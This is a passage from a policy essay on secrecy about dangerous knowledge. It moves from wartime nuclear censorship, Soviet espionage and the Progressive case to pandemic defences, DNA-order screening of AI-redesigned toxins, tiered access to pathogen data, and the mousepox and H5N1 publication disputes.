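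The German army knew about the boron by February 1942, when it reviewed the programme, but it reported that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. Germany was also short of coke, which it needed to make steel as well as graphite. American physicists had seriously considered giving up on graphite too, until they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. They then used the highest wartime priority to take over a manufacturer's production. If Fermi had published in 1940, German physicists might have suspected impurities sooner, but they would still have lacked suitable graphite.

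Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, also consider heavy water the right choice for Germany. They report that the Germans did read a sensitive American paper, the letter from Berkeley, which reached them in 1940 and from which they learned that a reactor would produce element 94, the future plutonium. The army's 1942 review discussed the element's promise at length, but the programme had not changed its technical work in response to the letter. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, only a study of what nuclear energy might offer. The historian Mark Walker disagrees about how hard the German scientists tried, but he too finds that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

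Historians therefore have good reason to doubt that the silence on graphite held Germany back. It may, however, have slowed research in Britain. Joliot-Curie's colleagues fled there in 1940, still committed to heavy water, and British physicists followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Weart points out that Fermi's graphite result could have changed their approach.

### How the silence gave itself away

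In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin and urged him to restart Soviet research.

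Flerov's letter was one of several prompts for Stalin's atomic weapons programme. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had already called for military work on atomic energy, relying on research papers that had mostly appeared abroad. That September, a Soviet spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which funded David Holloway's research on the Soviet programme. Stalin began a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, after hearing from both scientists and spies. Its scientific director, Kurchatov, still complained after the progress of 1943–44 that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory".

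Flerov could draw his conclusion because the silence was so complete. According to Popp and colleagues, the Berkeley letter of June 1940 was the last article on fission published in the United States during the war. If editors had kept printing harmless papers by the same physicists, the silence would have been less noticeable.

### Compartments and spies

Between 1939 and 1943, the physicists' voluntary censorship gradually became military secrecy. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. He relied on compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their own work. *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021) recounts that he also used code names, background checks, guards, wiretaps, press censorship and deliberate misinformation. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and roughly half a million over the whole war.

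Groves also wanted to keep the project from Congress. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* reports a podcast interview in which Wellerstein said that the project's managers feared losing their funding more than they feared spies, since Congress could have shut the project down. Harry Truman, who had investigated rumours of the project as a senator, learned about the bomb only 12 days after he became president, when Stalin had already known about it for years. Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors were better at stopping leaks to the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies.

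The spies worked inside the compartmentalized project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, moved to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1944 and gave the Soviet Union key information on implosion, the method that detonated the plutonium bomb. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, describes how the physicist Theodore Hall independently passed on the same secret at the age of 19. David Greenglass also spied at Los Alamos. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians had identified a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design.

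The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. A Federation of American Scientists newsletter cites estimates that spies saved Soviet scientists about two years, and MiGFlug gives historians' estimates as one to two years. If two years is right, the American monopoly would have lasted about six years without the spies, instead of about four.

Wellerstein, whose *Restricted Data* (2021) is the main history of American nuclear secrecy, doubts that the spies saved so much time. In *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of the book with him (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), two of the reviewers, the historians Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, summarise his view: espionage sped up the Soviet bomb little, if at all. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to obtain uranium and build reactors. The historian Michael Gordin has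 pointed out that basic materials such as solder and epoxy also differed between the two countries, so Soviet scientists with full American details still had to establish the properties of their own materials.

American forecasts do not show how much espionage sped up the Soviet bomb, which was first tested in 1949. In 1946 one group of physicists predicted a Soviet bomb in about five years, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* Two years later Arthur Compton, who had directed a major Manhattan Project laboratory, expected it no earlier than 1952 and said he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. Espionage may partly explain why these forecasts were too late. But many Westerners also thought the Soviet Union was technologically backward, as The New York Review of Books notes, and would probably have guessed too late even without the espionage.

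### The Smyth Report

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the American government published a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves, who had kept the project secret from Congress, authorised the history's release. Lebovic and Mistry explain that officials wanted to give the public enough information to keep it from demanding more. Wellerstein sees this disclosure as a form of control, because releasing some information helped officials insist on keeping the rest secret.

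The report described the basic physics and the main administrative decisions, and left out most of the engineering, chemistry and metallurgy. This division made sense if other countries' physicists could work out the physics but would need years to develop the industrial processes. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, wrote to Truman in September 1945 that the secret lay mainly in the details of construction and manufacture, so sharing scientific knowledge would give away very little.

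Soviet scientists read the Smyth Report, and a Russian translation appeared in 1946. American physicists also used it. At the University of Pennsylvania, William Stephens and eight colleagues held seminars to learn what they could about nuclear energy. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how they started from the report and moved into sensitive subjects that it had avoided. They had notes ready for publication by early 1946.

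The report also misled the public. Because it described so much physics, it encouraged people to believe that the bomb depended on a single scientific secret that somebody might steal, and this belief shaped the law that followed.

### Knowledge that is born secret

Many who built the wartime system expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war. Some scientists wanted the peacetime law to focus on nuclear materials. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, thought the government should control them more tightly than documents. In early 1946, while a congressional committee was drafting the law, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, suggests that without this leak Congress might never have created the legal category of Restricted Data.

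The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Unlike most official secrets, this information is secret unless the government releases it. The definition isn't limited by who produced the information, so it can cover a calculation by a private citizen who has never seen a government document and, in principle, the work of a foreign scientist. Lawyers and historians call such information "born secret".

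Harris (2021) notes in *How nuclear information has been hidden* that the penalties for breaking nuclear secrecy could include prison and even execution. The Federation of American Scientists calls the government's power over private work constitutionally questionable and says officials last used that power in 2001.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which administered the Act, soon stretched the category further by covertly applying it to information that might damage the commission's own position. This included information about experiments in which doctors had injected terminally ill patients with plutonium, without their knowledge or consent, to see how quickly the body would excrete it. This misuse of classification, which the broad legal definition made easier, fits Kantrowitz's view that organisations come to use secrecy to hide their own wrongdoing.

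The government also released a great deal of research after 1954, when it wanted to promote nuclear power at home and abroad. This research helped fill 16 volumes for an international conference in Geneva in 1955, and a second conference in 1958 produced another 33 volumes. Officials tried to separate peaceful knowledge from dangerous knowledge, but the boundary was unstable because reactors and uranium enrichment machines can serve both civilian and military purposes.

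### The Progressive case

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland, a journalist and activist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Such bombs depend on a design idea that Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951. The physicist Hans Bethe considered this idea "a real secret to protect", unlike the basic idea of the first atomic bomb. Morland had little training in physics and no security clearance. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Teller.

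The Department of Energy could not try to stop Morland's article without suggesting that he was right, but if it did nothing, the article would appear. The department offered to remove the sensitive parts, but the editors wanted a public fight over censorship, and the government asked a federal court to block publication. It argued that the article contained Restricted Data even though Morland had assembled it from public sources. Lawyers call this kind of argument the mosaic theory, because it holds that harmless pieces of information can form a secret when combined. The government therefore had to tell the court, and in effect everyone who followed the case, that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous.

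The government eventually dropped the case. Its lawyers had struggled to find out how much was already public, and one admitted that "nobody could know". According to Roebke, Morland had also discovered that officials had declassified the secret by mistake. *The Progressive* published the article that November. Because the case ended this way, the courts never finally decided whether the government can treat private work as born secret.

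Morland's success showed that a determined amateur could infer the outline of a secret design from hints in public sources. By then the idea had stayed secret from the public for 28 years, much longer than it had from states with strong weapons programmes. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all built hydrogen bombs. The case did not show that a reader could build such a bomb, which also takes materials and engineering. The government's Nth Country Experiment had already tested in the 1960s how far physicists could get with published information.

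### The Khan network

Centrifuges enrich uranium for both power stations and bombs by spinning it as a gas. American officials tried to persuade West Germany and the Netherlands to adopt secrecy rules for centrifuges like those in the United States. Those two countries and Britain then formed a consortium, URENCO, to enrich uranium for power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge blueprints from one of URENCO's Dutch contractors in the 1970s.

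The blueprints were valuable because centrifuges are hard to develop. Popp and colleagues describe how German scientists, starting from an American design, tried to build them during the war but never got beyond experiments. The later British, Dutch and German machines succeeded only after many years of work on materials. Someone with the finished designs could avoid much of this work.

Pakistan used what Khan brought home, and he later built a black market whose customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. Jonathan Hunt, a historian writing with Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, notes that Pakistan and North Korea went on to acquire nuclear weapons. Fuchs and Hall had given secrets to one government, which guarded them closely, but Khan sold to several, so one theft helped spread the technology to countries that had no spies at URENCO. Even so, buying from him was not enough to make a bomb,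 since Libya bought centrifuge technology and never built one.

### Was the delay worth the cost?

The argument for nuclear secrecy is mainly that it gained time. Weart concludes that scientists can censor themselves when the danger is great enough, and that late secrecy "may be far better than never". Editors held back Turner's paper on plutonium, and the Berkeley team that discovered the element had to wait until after the war to publish the details, as Bernstein points out in *Secrets*. Estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet Union also support this argument. If stolen information saved Soviet scientists two years, keeping it secret would have delayed them by that long. A delay can also give governments time to agree on limits before more countries have weapons.

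Wellerstein is more skeptical. In a podcast interview reported by The National Interest, he said that secrecy may only "slow things down a little bit", and may not even do that very well. He would prefer measures that physically limit a country's ability to develop weapons. Lebovic and Mistry read his book as showing that the main obstacles to getting a bomb are material and political. But in the book Wellerstein admits that after many years of study he still doesn't know whether secrecy works.

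It is hard to judge from the evidence what nuclear secrecy achieved. Few countries have nuclear weapons, but secrecy is only one possible reason. Bombs are expensive, some governments do not want them, and others have accepted an ally's protection or given in to foreign pressure. Inspectors also monitor fissile material. Historians cannot test what would have happened during the Cold War if the designs had been published and everything else had stayed the same.

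The harm secrecy did to public debate is easier to document. In 1951 the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons did not know how many the United States had, what kinds they were or where the military kept them. The law entitled its members to ask, but the defence secretary, George Marshall, refused to tell them. When Americans later debated whether a president should be able to order a nuclear attack alone, Wellerstein found even experts too willing to say they didn't know enough to judge. He thought they did know enough, and noticed that hardly anyone argued that this supposed ignorance was a reason for less secrecy.

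Some critics believe that secrecy also made the world more dangerous. Bush warned Truman in 1945 that it would lead to a secret arms race and recommended international collaboration instead. Lebovic and Mistry argue that trying to keep the bomb secret worsened relations with the Soviet Union, and that historians should take the plans for international control more seriously. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė replies that Stalin was very unlikely to accept international control, and notes that Soviet leaders had their own reasons for secrecy.

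Much of what officials withheld was of little use to anyone building a bomb. In 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, began to release a complete list of American nuclear tests, about a fifth of which the government had never announced. She also disclosed the country's stocks of weapons material and details of the plutonium injections. One newspaper columnist compared her disclosures to the attack on Pearl Harbor. Citizens could use this information to judge what their government had done, but a foreign weapons programme needed design details and manufacturing methods. Critics of secrecy such as Lebovic and Mistry accept that a government may have to protect those.

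## Which pandemic defences can be developed in the open?

Secrecy about pathogens can hinder defenders more than secrecy about bomb designs does, because vaccine designers need some of the same facts as attackers. But many pandemic defences don't depend on facts about a particular pathogen. For example, a good respirator filters out a virus that nobody has identified yet.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, makes the fullest case for relying on defences of this kind. But he also wants governments to stop researchers from identifying and announcing viruses that could cause a new pandemic, because he believes that thousands of people would then be able to make them. The delay would give governments time to build defences, which he describes publicly and at length because an attacker gains little from reading about them.

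### Defences that work against many pathogens

Every pathogen that could cause a pandemic carries DNA or RNA and must multiply exponentially to spread. Esvelt therefore proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and looking for any fragment whose share keeps growing exponentially. This method does not require knowing a pathogen's sequence in advance. In 2022 he estimated that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and a basic global network as little as tens of millions. Tests for known sequences are more sensitive, but they depend on the attacker not knowing which sequences they target, so he would not rely on them for the first warning.

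His next defence is protective equipment for the roughly one in ten Americans who keep food, water, power, policing and health care going. He has in mind a respirator that has a battery-powered pump and is comfortable enough to wear all day. When he wrote, nobody had developed a cheap version that would reliably stop every respiratory pathogen, but he thought it would probably need no fundamental advance.

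Cleaner indoor air protects people without their having to do anything. Better ventilation helps, but is expensive and often noisy. Esvelt is more hopeful about lamps that emit ultraviolet light at wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres, which kills viruses and bacteria but does not seem to penetrate beyond the outermost layer of the skin and eyes. As of 2022, there were few safety studies, and nobody had tested whether the lamps reduce infections in human populations. Esvelt doubted that the lamps then available could by themselves contain a new virus as contagious as measles. They might still pay for themselves by preventing common infections, which cost the United States roughly $300 billion in 2017.

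Filters, lamps and respirators come closer than the immune system to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. An attacker who has read a respirator's specifications still has to get a virus through the filter. Engineers can also design these defences, test them in public and replace the ones that fail.

Vaccines can be developed partly in the open. The technology for making them quickly works against many viruses, and governments can build the factories openly. But a finished vaccine targets specific viruses, and Esvelt warns that a skilled adversary might engineer a virus to resist a vaccine that is publicly known. He also thinks vaccines will arrive too late. The G7 countries want to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but the omicron variant of the coronavirus infected about a quarter of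 people in the United States within 100 days of being sequenced in November 2021. He still recommends investing in vaccine factories and stockpiling broad-spectrum vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Publicity can even make a stockpile a better deterrent. The United States has advertised its store of smallpox vaccine, which Esvelt puts at 300 million doses, partly to persuade enemies that an attack would fail. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases its programme for American biodefence on a similar idea.

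Esvelt gives good reasons to think that publishing these defences would do little harm. But governments and employers may not pay for them, and until they do, people will depend more on vaccines and tests, which require knowledge of the pathogen.

### The coronavirus genome

The first months of COVID-19 show how much defenders can gain from knowing a pathogen's genome. A team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen finished sequencing the new coronavirus on 5 January 2020. Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to publish without permission. On 11 January, Zhang's Australian collaborator Edward Holmes posted the genome on a public website with Zhang's agreement.

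Other scientists used the genome immediately. On 13 January Thailand announced the first confirmed case outside China, and WHO published a protocol for a diagnostic test developed in Berlin. On the same day Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received the vaccine in Seattle on 16 March, 65 days after the genome appeared. American regulators authorised it for emergency use on 18 December.

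The designers could work this fast because of years of earlier research on two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. But they still needed the new genome, which Zhang's team had finished sequencing six days before anyone posted it. If it had appeared a week later, diagnostic tests would also have come later, at a time when every infected traveller could start an outbreak, and the vaccine might have come a week later too. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year of use, an average of more than 250,000 a week. A week's delay to the whole vaccination campaign might therefore have led to deaths on that scale, although manufacturers could perhaps have made up some of the time.

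The genome gave attackers very little by comparison. The virus was already spreading in Wuhan, so releasing it deliberately would have added little to the harm. The balance would be different for an equally dangerous virus that existed only in a bat colony or a laboratory freezer. Nobody would need a vaccine against it yet, and the published genome might be an attacker's only way to get the virus.

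### Do defenders have to know the threat first?

The main objection to relying on general defences is that defenders have to know what they are defending against. Vaccine makers had a head start in 2020 because they were already familiar with related viruses. Some scientists conclude that researchers should find dangerous animal viruses before they reach people, and rank them by threat.

The American government paid for such searches from 2009 to 2020 through PREDICT, a programme run by USAID, its foreign aid agency. In October 2021 USAID launched a $125 million successor, DEEP VZN, to look for unknown viruses in wildlife in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Washington State University led the work, according to *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* (Donovan Smith, 2023).

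In December 2021, two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's head, Samantha Power, to shut down the agency's virus-hunting programme, DEEP VZN, according to BMJ Group. Power told them she would start a review. In July 2023 USAID told Senate staff that it was ending the programme, and it later cited "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Some critics feared that a researcher would catch a virus from an animal or a sample and start an outbreak. U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* reports that White House staff also worried that foreign actors could use the data to develop weapons. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against this kind of research, quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who says the programmes have no practical civilian benefits.

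Supporters consider searching for unknown viruses cheap insurance against pandemics. The most ambitious plan, the Global Virome Project, would have cost $1.2 billion over ten years, which *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects* describes as tiny next to the economic losses from a pandemic. *Temporal Dynamics, Discovery, and Emergence of Human-Transmissible RNA Viruses* calls discovery a fundamental part of every workable strategy for spotting high-risk viruses before they infect people. Researchers would then rank the viruses by risk, either by studying the ecology of their hosts or by using machine learning to predict a virus's traits from its genome. The data for both methods are incomplete and biased.

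Searching for viruses in animals and insects has a weak record of leading to vaccines. *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* (Aatresh and Lipsitch, 2025) found that, of the roughly 250 viruses known to infect people, scientists had isolated only 11 in animals or insects before the first human outbreak. Three of the 11 later caused notable outbreaks: monkeypox, Rift Valley fever and Zika. Scientists have known about Rift Valley fever since 1931 and Zika since 1947, but neither had a licensed human vaccine when the paper was published. The PREDICT programme collected more than 500,000 samples but found only one new virus species known to make people ill. Its researchers identified that virus while helping to investigate an existing outbreak.

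Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026), in *The value of virological research in wildlife*, reply that counting licensed vaccines understates the value of field research. Vaccines take many years to develop and are hard to test against viruses that aren't circulating. Field research also has other uses. For example, health workers who know which bat colonies carry Marburg virus can warn people who live nearby, and farmers who know that a dangerous flu strain has reached migrating birds can protect their animals and workers.

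Lipsitch and Aatresh (2026) answer in *Reply to Lowen et al.* that supporters themselves had promised vaccines. They add that their criticism applies only to cataloguing unknown viruses, and that they value monitoring known ones. Lowen and colleagues accept that simple cataloguing probably has little direct public health benefit at present. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to fund than their titles suggest. GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024), a review by the American government's audit office, found that field research helps in responding to outbreaks and has some predictive value, but that its contribution to prevention is hard to establish.

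None of these assessments weighs deliberate misuse in any detail, but Esvelt does in a short calculation. He reports that animal viruses able to cause a pandemic are thought to outnumber the severe natural pandemics in a typical century by more than a hundred to one. The average such virus therefore has less than a 1% chance of causing one naturally in a century, or roughly 0.01% a year. If publicly identifying the virus creates a 1% chance each year that somebody releases it, the identification would be expected to kill about a hundred people for every person it could save, even if it allowed health officials to prevent the natural pandemic with certainty.

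Esvelt's 1% is a guess based on past cases of scientifically trained people who wanted to kill on a large scale. If the true figure were 0.01%, the expected harm and benefit would be about equal. The calculation also uses an average virus, whereas ranking is meant to find the viruses most likely to infect people. But a reliable ranking would be more useful to an attacker too, who would no longer have to work out which virus to choose.

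Esvelt would spend the money on responding faster. He proposes helping communities sequence the cause of an outbreak within a day of detecting it, in places where animal viruses are likely to cross into people. Within ten days, manufacturers would deliver 100,000 tests and 100,000 doses of a trial vaccine for use around the first cases. Defenders would still need to know the pathogen, but they would identify it when it appeared, as they did in January 2020. They would have less time to prepare, so the plan depends on the general defences to slow the spread.

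The American government has continued to move away from virus discovery. According to SafetyNews, in June 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped work at its network of centres that collect viruses from animals and insects, calling the research unsafe without explaining why.

### Why secret biodefence looks like a weapons programme

Esvelt advises governments against studying dangerous viruses in secret as a way to get the benefits of the research without the risks of publication. It would be very hard to use the results privately to protect the public, and classified information seldom stays secret forever. Other states would also suspect a weapons programme if they learned of the work.

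The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 makes this suspicion hard to dispel. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification. A laboratory needs a dangerous strain whether it wants to test a vaccine against it or make a weapon from it. Inspectors cannot observe which purpose a laboratory has, and the convention provides for no regular inspections. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

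In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet and tested it without live agents to see how well it worked. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had reported and to check whether the American vaccine protected against it.

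American officials said all three were defensive and legal, but government lawyers had disagreed about the bomblet. The convention's exception for protective work appears in its clause on biological agents, not in the clause banning weapons designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that members exchange to build trust. Six weeks before the newspaper's report, it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because inspectors might expose its biodefence secrets. If another country had secretly copied an American bomblet, American intelligence analysts would probably have counted it as evidence of a weapons programme.

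Secrecy of this kind can start a race that nobody intended. A state that suspects its rival of developing weapons has a reason to study the same agents in secret, which then confirms the rival's fears. Governments can reduce the danger by declaring that a project exists, what it is for and who oversees it, even if they withhold some of its results. This is easier when most of their biodefence is the kind that Esvelt describes, because installing air filters does not look like preparing for an attack.

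### The screening test of 2023

Some defences contain details that would help an attacker. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* warns that work on vaccines and treatments can produce insights into how to engineer viruses. Experiments that enhance pathogens are the most disputed example. Another is the screening of DNA orders, because a test that exposes a weakness in the screening also reveals it to attackers.

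Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft tested whether the software would recognise toxins that AI had redesigned. It missed almost all of them, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. When they brought the results to a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official who had also raised concerns about DEEP VZN, advised them not to distribute their paper.

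They handled the finding like a software flaw. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they consulted the company's computer security staff and worked confidentially on a fix with DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. Jacob Beal, a scientist at one of the software makers, asked whom they could safely tell. The group decided it could tell anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since such a person was already close to knowing the result.

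The researchers released a preprint in December 2024, and *Science* published the study in October 2025. By then the companies had had two years to respond. According to the study's summary on Eric Horvitz's website, the updated software was much better at detecting the redesigned proteins most likely to work like the originals. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, puts the detection rate for the most dangerous sequences at 97%. It also notes that the proteins were computer predictions, so nobody could say how harmful real versions would be.

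*Science* published the finding and reported that a fix existed. The sensitive data and software went to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, which provides them through managed access with several tiers. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the service permanently, and that to its knowledge no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. Permanent funding matters because later researchers can't get the restricted data if nobody remains to review their applications.

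Coordinated disclosure worked here because the weakness was in software and the researchers could reach the people who maintained it. Because the result was published, screening companies outside the original group also learned that they needed an update, and governments learned that they needed to test the software regularly. The remaining 3% is a reason to keep the test data closed.

### Who has to screen, and what stays on the list

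Fixing a flaw in DNA screening does not help if a supplier does not screen. In 2022 Esvelt estimated that the members of an industry group who had agreed to screen supplied about 80% of the market. On 5 November 2026 the United States announced a stricter policy, which comes fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software that a government standards institute has verified, check who their customers are and report suspicious orders. Laboratory machines that print DNA may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding.

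The policy does not cover buyers who use only private money. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. Bills in both chambers would do this in part.

Engineers could publish the design of a screening system and keep only its list of hazards secret, as Kerckhoffs recommended for a cipher and its key. Esvelt helped to found SecureDNA, which aims to build a free central service that checks encrypted DNA orders. A scientist who discovered a new hazard could report it privately to the list's curators. They would add it along with many harmless decoys, so that suppliers could block orders for it without learning what it was. But if someone stole the list, the curators could not change the hazards as they would change a key.

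### Access levels for pathogen data

AI has made some biological data more sensitive, because a model can learn from thousands of measurements that would mean little to a human reader. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Some of the same researchers found that a model predicted changes in the coronavirus better after they gave it more data on human viruses. These results suggest that controlling the data can limit models' abilities.

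They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they can infect. Level 3 covers data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment. Level 4 covers data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones.

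The safeguards become stricter with each level. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computing facility and take away only results that its staff had checked. Medical researchers in England already study patient records this way. Any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the facility.

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data, and would lift them for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Under that exception, scientists could still have posted the coronavirus genome in January 2020. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related proposal in *Science*, recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions. EBRC (2026), an American engineering-biology consortium, has called for federal managed access to sensitive biological data. Yassif, of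 NTI, describes a framework for tiered access to powerful biological AI models.

Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary, and they assume that a model needs detailed measurements of what viruses do before it can help anyone make a more dangerous one. Some models already predict how well a virus will fare from its sequence alone. If future models can learn enough from ordinary genomes, restrictions meant for a tiny share of biological data would have to cover far more of it, and they would start to obstruct work on vaccines.

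### How much of pandemic defence can be open?

The case for developing defences openly is strongest for tools that would still work if an attacker had read everything about them. Air cleaning, respirators, untargeted surveillance and vaccine factories all meet this standard, at least in principle. They could also replace some work that now depends on more sensitive knowledge. For example, a country with clean indoor air and good respirators has less need to predict which animal virus will come next.

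The case for sharing knowledge about a particular pathogen depends on whether it is already spreading. During an outbreak, delay leads to deaths and secrecy offers little protection. Before an outbreak, publishing evidence that an obscure virus could cause a pandemic may help an attacker more than it helps anyone designing a vaccine, and the case for withholding that evidence is strongest when it is most convincing.

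Defenders also need some closed material, such as the data from the screening test. They can still disclose that it exists, who may use it and what the work is for. The 2001 projects had no such public account, so other countries found it much harder to believe that the projects were defensive.

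## What happened when dangerous pathogen results were published or withheld?

Since 2001, four research results have set off long public arguments about whether scientists should publish findings that might help someone attack people with a disease or toxin. The scientists eventually published three in full. They withheld one piece of data from the fourth, and other laboratories later found that its main conclusion was wrong.

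### Mousepox (2001)

Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse plagues found that a genetic change let the mousepox virus kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is harmless to people, but it is related to smallpox, so the same change might have helped smallpox escape its vaccine.

Two committees had approved the experiment in advance, one at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and one that advised the government on genetic work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that the researchers had mentioned the possibility of a lethal virus but thought it unlikely. According to Ron Jackson, one of the two lead researchers, neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment.

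Once they had the result, Jackson and his colleague Ian Ramshaw consulted other scientists, including the smallpox experts Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO then asked the Australian government, which had no objection because the work had not violated the Biological Weapons Convention. A peaceful experiment passes that test even if its results would be very useful to an attacker. According to Lewis and colleagues, the government also gave a better reason, which was that publication would warn other groups who might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be.

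The *Journal of Virology* published the full paper in February 2001. It had printed similar papers in 1996 and 1998, and Jackson counted four earlier papers describing the same kind of effect in a related virus, so nobody expected trouble. But Ramshaw had mentioned the work and what it might mean for the smallpox vaccine in a *New Scientist* interview on another subject. The magazine timed an article to the paper's publication, and other media took up the story. A spokesman for Porton Down, Britain's biodefence laboratory, said that informing scientists about such dangers inevitably risked "bringing possibilities to the attention of the unscrupulous". Media interest revived that October, after someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The publicity was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because similar findings had been in print for years and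 the press now explained how they might be used.

Some experts thought the paper had done a service by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox, which prompted work on drugs. Others thought information about making smallpox worse could only endanger society. A second group at the same Australian institution argued that the researchers could have predicted the result and should not have done the experiment. Holtcamp (2012) points out in *One Study, Two Paths* that neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about the spread of smallpox stocks, so they were judging the risk of misuse without knowing who might be able to misuse the result.

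### H5N1 bird flu (2011–12)

H5N1 bird flu rarely spreads from person to person, but two research groups each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. The American government paid for both studies. Lewis and colleagues cite a WHO count in which 454 of the 860 people with confirmed H5N1 infections since 2003 had died. The true death rate may be lower, because the count leaves out people who never saw a doctor. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014) quotes Fouchier describing his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

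Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In the autumn of 2011 both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that the American government created after the anthrax letters. Its members had security clearance, but they could only make recommendations. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, says the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and raised the alarm. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (2022) says the journals' editors asked for the review, and that nobody had ever withheld the results of publicly funded research at this stage because of possible misuse. In 2005 the American health department had asked a journal not to publish a study of how an attacker might poison the milk supply, but the journal published it anyway.

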